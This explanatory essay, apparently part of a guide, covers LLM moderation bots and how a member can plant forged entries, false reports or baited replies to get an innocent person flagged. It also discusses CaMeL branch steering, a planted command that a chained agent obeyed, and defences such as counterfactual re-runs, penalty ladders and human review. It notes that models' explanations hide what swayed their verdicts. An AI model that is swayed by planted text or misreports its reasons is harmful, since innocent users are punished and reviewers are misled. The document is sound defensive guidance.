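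#### Randomness and cost

A flag can also disappear by chance. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which identical runs of one judging model disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, even with settings meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. The operator should therefore run each version several times. If the model flags Ben in all five runs with Cal's text and in none of the five without it, chance alone would produce that split about once in 250 cases.

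The number of extra model calls depends on how much text the code removes at a time. In the example community with 100,000 messages and 1,395 flags, a batch moderator would make 4,000 calls if it read 25 new messages at a time. One re-run for each flag adds about a third more calls. Removing one member's text at a time shows whose text affected the flag, but with nine people in each batch it adds about 11,000 calls, nearly three times the original number, before any repeats.

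Removing one member at a time also misses collusion. If Cal and a friend tell the same story about Ben, the flag may remain when the code removes either one's text, because the other's is still there. Removing everybody's text at once avoids this, but it also removes Ana's teasing, which shows that Ben was talking about a game.

The same method can test whether the model applies the operator's rule. Anichkov and colleagues built a model judge that decides whether a text breaks a professional code of ethics. When they replaced the relevant rule with one from another profession, 91% of the judge's violation verdicts changed to no violation. If a model still flags Ben after the operator swaps the rule against threats for a rule about spoilers, it is probably applying its own standard of bad behaviour instead of the operator's rule.

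#### Tracing the cause afterwards

Other software, such as the methods described in *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025), helps investigate attacks by estimating which parts of the input contributed most to an answer. If the trace for Ben's flag leads mainly to a staff note posted by Cal, a moderator knows to read that note first. Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable, because a model under an attacker's influence can invent a justification. An operator who rents a closed model can run the trace on an open one, as *AttnTrace* suggests, but the open model may rely on different passages.

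### Both checks on the Scrabble log

Suppose Cal adds a seventh message to the Scrabble log, containing a line break and a fake entry in which Ben threatens to come to Cal's house. The model flags member 2 (Ben), cites message 7 and quotes the threat. The code finds the words in message 7, but its table lists member 3 (Cal) as the author, so it rejects the flag on Ben.

The code should not automatically transfer the flag to Cal. The same mismatch would arise if Ana quoted a threat that Cal had sent her and the model correctly blamed Cal while citing Ana's message. A bot that always punished the author of the cited message would then punish Ana, the victim.

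Now suppose Cal's seventh message says only that Ben threatened him yesterday. The model flags Ben and quotes "You're next" from message 5. The message exists, Ben wrote it, and the quotation is exact, so the evidence check passes. The code then removes everything Cal wrote and runs the case again. Ana's messages still show that she and Ben were discussing a game, and the model no longer flags Ben. The bot withholds the penalty and tells a moderator that the flag depended on Cal's messages.

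Cal's best option is baiting. He could ask Ben about the blank tile in a private message and get him to answer "I'll murder you" in the channel. If the model flags Ben, the evidence check passes. The re-run without Cal's channel messages passes too, because those messages didn't affect the verdict. A moderator who sees two successful checks may trust this false accusation more than an unchecked one.

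### Limiting what a verdict can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all their designs on one principle, that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. A judging model should therefore not be able to delete messages or ban members. It returns a message number, a rule number and a quotation, and separate code decides what happens next. In that code, the operator can, for example, limit a flag to hiding the message until a person has reviewed it. With that limit, Cal may still get Ben flagged, but he can't get Ben banned before a person has reviewed the flag.

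The same separation works for false reports. The code can use a report to choose which message the model should judge, and send the reporter's explanation only to a human moderator. The model then never reads Cal's claim about what "You're next" referred to. This is safer than showing the model the claim with a warning, because defensive prompts restored only part of the accuracy lost to smearing.

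CaMeL, a design for AI agents, enforces this kind of separation more strictly. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a program that lists every step in advance. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. As the program runs, other software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against the operator's policies before any action. Untrusted text can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it cannot add a new one.

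In a moderation system, the program might use the second model to check whether a message breaks a rule, and hide the message if the answer is yes. Cal could not make this system ban Ben, rewrite the rules or send the moderators' logs to a stranger. He could still mislead the second model into answering yes about Ben's message, and the program would then hide it, because that is one of its planned branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this attack "branch steering". CaMeL limits what the system can do after a false verdict, but it does not prevent the false verdict.

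In He and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL stopped every standard attack, but it also reduced the agents' ordinary performance by about 20% and used about five times as much text. It adds little protection for a bot that can only hide messages, since a few lines of ordinary code give that bot nearly the same guarantee.

Another limit is that the guarantee holds only where the software tracks the data, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database containing a planted command, and another included a summary of the results in its instructions to the third. The third treated the whole text as instructions and obeyed the command. A moderation system could make the same mistake if one model summarised the chat and a second read the summary as though the operator had written it.

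### Turning rules into fixed code

Some rules don't need a model to read the chat. vibe-mod, a tool for Reddit moderators, uses an LLM once, when a moderator writes a rule in plain English. If the rule is ambiguous, the tool asks the moderator to clarify it, for example by specifying how new a "brand-new" account is. It then shows the rule as a set of exact conditions, and once the moderator approves them, ordinary code applies them to every post. Moderators can preview the rule on recent posts and undo any action for 30 days, and the rule runs for 24 hours without acting.

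*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar system for legislation, in which an LLM writes named rules and links each one to the clause it came from. In both systems, people can read the rules before they affect anyone, and the same input always gives the same result. Cal can't sway that result with his story about Ben, because no model reads it.

However, fixed code can only check conditions that a program can measure. The site's examples for vibe-mod include "Send off-topic posts to the mod queue", which becomes a search for posts already labeled "off-topic". Another rule, against too many emojis, becomes a test of whether more than 20% of the characters are outside the basic English set. That test would catch nearly every post in Russian or Japanese, so fixed code can also make false accusations. But a moderator can see why and correct the rule. For a rule against threats, a program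 could do little better than a keyword filter.

An operator could use fixed code for rules about links, length or account age, and a model only for rules about meaning. This reduces the number of verdicts that planted text can influence, but the model would still handle accusations of threats, which are the most serious.

### The price of context

Showing the model only Ben's message is the safest way to stop Cal from influencing the verdict on Ben. But Ben's message looks innocent only when read with the conversation about Scrabble, part of which Cal writes.

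One compromise is to judge the message twice, once alone and once with the conversation, and compare the answers. The table shows why no fixed rule for combining the two answers is safe. It applies when the bot has no saved copy of a message that Cal edited or deleted.

| Message alone | With the conversation | What a guilty member may have done | What an innocent member may have done |
|---|---|---|---|
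| Flagged | Flagged | Made an open threat | Answered a joke that Cal then deleted |
| Flagged | Not flagged | Made a threat that a friend passed off as a joke | Boasted about Scrabble |
| Not flagged | Flagged | Written "See you tonight" to someone who had told him to stay away | Written "Yes, of course" before Cal edited the question |

If the bot acts only when it flags a message both alone and in context, other people's words can no longer turn a harmless message into an offence. This stops Cal's edited question from working, but it also leaves Ana unprotected when "See you tonight" is a threat. Acting on either flag catches that threat but also punishes Ben for boasting. For automatic penalties, the first policy seems better, because a person can still look into the cases it leaves out. Requiring both flags doesn't help Ben when he is baited, since his reply looks bad alone and nothing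 in the conversation excuses it.

Saved copies reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A bot that records every channel would keep provocations that were posted there and later deleted, but it would miss any made in private messages, in voice calls or on other platforms. Most members would object to a bot that recorded those too.

Some cases remain uncertain even with a complete record. Suppose Ben and Cal fell out last month and have been joking stiffly since. "Keep talking, Cal. You're next" might be a boast about Scrabble, a warning, or a boast that Ben knew would sound like a warning. Two moderators who knew both men might still disagree about whether it broke the rule, even with every identifier correct and every quotation exact.

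## What should happen between a flag and a punishment?

Some flags remain uncertain after every check, such as a flag on a boast that might also be a warning. The operator must still decide what the software does with them, and that decision largely determines how much harm a false accusation does. If the bot hides Ben's message "You're next" and a moderator restores it an hour later, Ben loses little. If the bot bans him, he loses touch with his friends in the server and may never learn why.

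### What a wrongful ban costs

A wedding photographer in New Zealand lost his Facebook account in May 2026, hours after posting that he wanted a paid babysitter. Facebook's owner, Meta, told him that it did not allow people to exploit others for profit. In FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026), he estimates that he has missed over $6,000 in bookings. Meta also kept charging him for adverts he could no longer pause. A nutrition coach lost her accounts for nine months before Meta told her that the cause was material showing her toddler running around at the beach. She was glad that Meta checked for such things, but said it could have just told her to remove the material.

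One ban can also lead to others. *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, an October 2026 article on the German site netzpolitik.org, describes a Berlin journalist who lost the Instagram accounts of his podcast and his equipment rental business because Meta had blocked the Facebook account linked to them. Banned gamers can lose their rankings, streaming income and items they have spent years collecting, according to the law firm Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave* (2026).

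An operator can use these harms to decide how reliable flags must be before the bot acts on them. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, *b* the harm a penalty prevents if the member is guilty, and *h* the harm it does if the member is innocent. The penalty does more good than harm if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *h* / (*b* + *h*).

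Suppose that hiding a real threat prevents 4 units of harm and hiding a harmless boast does 1 unit. Hiding flagged messages is then worthwhile if more than 20% of flags are correct, as they were even in the example community, where precision was 29%. Now suppose that a wrongful ban does 50 units of harm if nobody reviews it. Because the bot has already hidden the message, an immediate ban only prevents what the member would have posted before a moderator read the case. If that prevents 5 units of harm, more than 91% of flags would have to be correct to justify the ban. These numbers are invented, but an immediate ban will usually add little benefit wherever moderators read cases promptly.

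### A ladder of penalties

The table shows a ladder that a small community could use.

| Step | Who decides | What the step should require |
|---|---|---|
| Send the case to a moderator | The bot | Any flag, including one that fails the evidence check |
| Hide the message until a moderator reads it | The bot | A flag that passes the evidence check |
| Stop the account from posting for a few hours | The bot | A flag for a serious offence that passes the evidence check, appears both with and without the conversation, and survives the counterfactual re-run |
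| Suspend the account for days or weeks | A moderator | The full log, including edits and deletions, and the member's reply |
| Ban the account permanently | Two moderators | Several violations that people have confirmed, or one very serious one, and a check for baiting or a hijacked account |

The bot can restrict a member for only a few hours, because a reply that someone baited the member into writing can pass every automatic check. The evidence check also proves only which account sent a message, and a stranger may have taken over that account.

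Even a warning accuses Ben in front of his friends if the bot posts it in the channel, and some of them may never see the correction. A private warning avoids this.

Banning members for repeated flags can also punish innocent people. Suppose the example community writes its 100,000 messages in a month, and the bot bans anyone who collects three flags in a year. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an innocent member who writes 100 messages a month will get an average of 1.2 false flags a year. The chance of getting three or more is about 12%, so the rule would ban more than 100 of the 950 innocent members. Cal would also need to trick the bot only three times in a year to get Ben banned. Only flags that a person has confirmed should count towards a heavier penalty.

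Large platforms have gaps in their range of penalties too. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) is the first case in which the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a permanent account ban. Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules. Its main restriction short of a permanent ban is to stop an account from broadcasting live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do. Meta had imposed this restriction on the account ten times, although the abuse was in ordinary posts. The Board suggested making such accounts read-only for a set period.

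The Board still upheld the ban, because the account had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. It criticised Meta for not reviewing the threats until she complained to employees she knew. That delay is the best argument for letting a bot hide messages before anyone has read the case, since a ladder that protects Ben by waiting for human review could leave Ana exposed to a real threat.

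### Riot's bans for severe abuse

Riot Games, the maker of the online game League of Legends, acts faster on severe cases. Players who made threats in chat used to lose access to chat but could join another match immediately. Since patch 26.5, released in 2026, Riot has also banned them from playing. The company explains in *Bans for Severely Abusive Chat* that players felt it was wrong to see abusive people queuing for more games, and that Riot already bans people for cheating and disruptive play. It also says it is confident in its detection models, but gives no error rates.

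The new bans cover hate speech, threats of violence and severe aggression. Calling a teammate an idiot can still bring a milder penalty if it happens often enough. Keeping the category narrow should limit false accusations, though League players constantly talk about killing each other in the game, which could be mistaken for threats.

Riot Games' *Community Pact* lists penalties that range from warnings and delays to permanent suspensions and bans on a player's device. Riot has no "three strikes" rule, so a serious enough first offence can lead to a permanent suspension. Players can appeal, and Riot promises to review each appeal manually.

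Riot also plans to let players report private messages sent after a match. Baiting is easier there because the two players can continue a quarrel with nobody watching. Riot could reduce the risk by having reviewers read the whole exchange instead of just the reported message.

Volunteer moderators could copy the general approach by letting the bot mute members for a few hours over apparent threats. They have less reason to copy the permanent bans, because Riot has paid staff to hear appeals, while a server with three moderators may take days to notice one.

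### What a human reviewer adds

A reviewer who approves every flag without reading the log only delays the penalty. Heavy workloads probably worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. The example community's 1,395 flags would take more than 46 hours to review at two minutes each. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 500 flags, or nearly 17 hours of work.

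It is unclear how often moderators defer to an LLM. Moderators overruled bots in Alipour and colleagues' Reddit logs, but the logs can't show how many wrong removals moderators reviewed and left in place. Most of those bots were simple filters, which may be easier to overrule than a model that gives reasons.

Human review has failed in at least one case. The BBC, quoted on Slashdot, reported that a human moderator double-checked an Instagram user's ban in June 2025 and concluded that the user had broken a rule. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. The reviewer may have deferred to the software or misjudged the case.

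Written explanations could make moderators defer to the model even more. In the smearing experiment, a model's explanations seldom mentioned that an objection had changed its verdict. A moderator who reads such an explanation before the log will probably look in the log for the evidence it cites. Whether this happens often in chat moderation is an open question, but showing the log first would take almost no effort.

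The reviewer should first see the raw log around the message, including the sender's account, any edit times and saved wordings, and a marker for each deleted message. The reviewer should then record a judgement before opening the model's verdict. Next should come the results of the automatic checks, with a note that passing them does not rule out baiting. The model's explanation and any report should come last, because Cal may have influenced both.

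An operator can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by adding invented cases with innocent members to the queue. Half the reviewers see the model's summary first and half see the log first. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 12 of 40 flags with the summary first and 4 of 40 with the log first. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty, so the operator would have fairly good reason to put the log first. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones they are.

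### What makes an appeal worth having

An appeal lets Ben add evidence that is missing from the log, such as the private message in which Cal provoked him. To do this, he needs to know which message the moderators objected to, which rule it supposedly broke and what part software played. Seuros, the developer whom Discord suspended, learned only that the violation concerned child safety.

The Oversight Board recommends that platforms let people explain their appeals in writing, and warns that appeals are ineffective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process". A model that misread "You're next" will probably misread it again, because the input is the same. In the smearing experiment, simply asking models to reconsider did not restore their correct verdicts.

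Adding Ben's explanation gives the model new information, but the explanation could also contain planted text. A guilty member could claim in an appeal that his threat was a joke. False objections from Lu and colleagues made Claude 4.5 clear most of the hateful posts it had first judged correctly. A person should therefore decide appeals against suspensions and bans, preferably someone who did not approve the original penalty. The model can still help by finding earlier messages the reviewer should read.

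#### Meta's wrongful bans

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. They appealed, and a week later Meta replied that it would permanently delete their information and they could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

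In CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*, a teacher in Chicago says that Meta banned him for alleged child sexual exploitation and rejected his appeal within minutes. That speed suggests, but doesn't prove, that no person read the appeal carefully. He and another banned user paid for a subscription that promises customer support, but neither got help.

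It is hard to tell how many of these bans were wrong. A Brazilian government complaints site received about 73,300 complaints alleging unjustified suspensions by Meta between January and September 2026, 585% more than in all of 2025, according to Sampi's *Reclamações contra Meta por bloqueios crescem 585% em 2026* (2026). People who broke the rules complain too, but a sudden increase in rule-breaking seems unlikely to explain most of the rise.

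Meta denies that AI has made matters worse. Its spokesman told the New York Times that the company's newer tools find 10% more violations than human reviewers do, with 13% fewer errors, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. So those five bans are weak evidence about LLMs. But the 13% figure doesn't show how many banned people were innocent, and it doesn't appear to measure appeals separately.

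Accounts also differ on who handles appeals. According to Constantin, Meta announced in March that AI would handle them. But Meta (2026) wrote in the announcement that people would "continue to play a key role" in decisions such as appeals of account disablement. Meta did not answer when netzpolitik.org asked whether a person reviews every appeal.

Using AI for support creates another risk. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A model that can restore or change accounts is a more valuable target for attackers than one that only advises a reviewer.

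### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers several of these problems. Article 17 requires hosting services to give people a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove content or suspend an account for breaking the law or the service's terms. The service must include the facts behind the decision, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools, and whether the decision followed a notice of illegal content. It identifies the sender of the notice only where strictly necessary, so Ben might learn that somebody had reported him without learning that it was Cal.

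Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". The article doesn't specify how much time a person must spend on a case, so it is unclear whether a hurried reviewer who accepts the model's answer would satisfy it. Under Article 21, people can take the dispute to a certified outside body, which charges them little or nothing but cannot bind the platform.

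Enforcement of the DSA has been slow. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta's complaint system did not let users explain themselves or attach documents. According to *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, the Commission had reached no final decision a year later. Meta says it gives reasons as the DSA requires, though several banned users told the site their notices named no specific rule.

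#### Small platforms and volunteers

Articles 20 and 21 do not apply to small companies, which in EU law generally means those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Article 17 has no such exemption.

The DSA's requirements are less clear for volunteer moderators. It defines content moderation as an activity of service "providers". Discord is the provider of its platform, so if a volunteer bans Ben from the Scrabble server, the DSA doesn't seem to require the volunteer to give reasons. It is also unclear whether Discord must, since it didn't make the decision and Ben may not have broken its terms. People who host their own Lemmy instance look more like providers, but the DSA covers services that people normally provide for payment, which may exclude a hobbyist.

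#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Hiding a Scrabble boast for an hour would hardly count as significant, but closing an account that someone's business depends on might.

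In September 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued draft guidelines on how the GDPR and the DSA fit together. The Board advises platforms that search for illegal content on their own initiative to avoid automated decisions with legal effects, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025). It also notes that even a small error rate can produce many errors on the largest platforms, as Mondaq's *Layered approach needed for compliance* reports.

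The GDPR may soon change, but the existing rules apply until the Council of the EU and the European Parliament reach a deal. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) lists GDPR changes that include a later deadline for reporting data breaches and new wording on pseudonymised data, but nothing on Article 22. Negotiations can begin only when the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

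#### New Zealand's inbox

In October 2025 a New Zealand minister opened an inbox through which small businesses could ask officials to pass their appeals to Meta. FutureFive reports that the ministry has forwarded 457 matters from about 192 people and businesses. The ministry doesn't know how many got their accounts back, because Meta won't share details of individual accounts. Businesses get someone to contact but no right to a decision. Publicity may work better. After reporters sent Meta the stories of five users, it said it had reactivated all their accounts, although two said they were still locked out.

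### Penalties for planting text

If Cal forges a threat in Ben's name, the moderators have good reason to punish Cal. Riot's rules forbid impersonation and other deceptive behaviour, and a small community could add a rule against trying to mislead the moderator about another member.

Such a rule can itself produce false accusations. Suppose Ana copies part of a private conversation into the channel, with names and times, to show that Cal has threatened her. Her message would look like a forged log entry. A member who writes "mods, ban Ben" after losing a game is probably joking. People also edit questions to correct spelling and delete messages they regret.

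The counterfactual re-run can't settle the matter either. It shows that a flag on Ben depended on Cal's words, but the flag would also depend on them if Cal had honestly reported a real threat. Cal could even use the rule against Ben by daring him to type an order to the bot and then reporting him for it.

If few members plant text, most automatic accusations of planting could be wrong. Suppose 5 of 1,000 members do it, and a detector catches 4 of them while wrongly accusing 1% of the rest. It accuses about 14 people, of whom about 10 are innocent.

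Article 23 of the DSA offers a cautious model for a related problem. Platforms must suspend processing notices from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. They must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of the total they were, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. One false report about Ben would not be enough to trigger a suspension.

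The article applies to notices of illegal content, so it wouldn't cover every complaint about broken server rules, and it exempts small companies. But volunteers can adopt the same approach. After a warning, the bot could leave Cal's messages out of the context it uses to judge other people, and send his reports only to a human moderator. He could still post and ask for help, so this would do him little harm if he turned out to be innocent. The bot might lose context that another member needs, and a moderator would have to supply it.

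A suspension or ban for planting text should require more. A moderator should have the original message, evidence that Cal knew it was false or kept trying different versions, and his answer to the accusation. If his only offence is a claim about a private conversation that nobody else can check, the moderators may have to punish neither him nor Ben.
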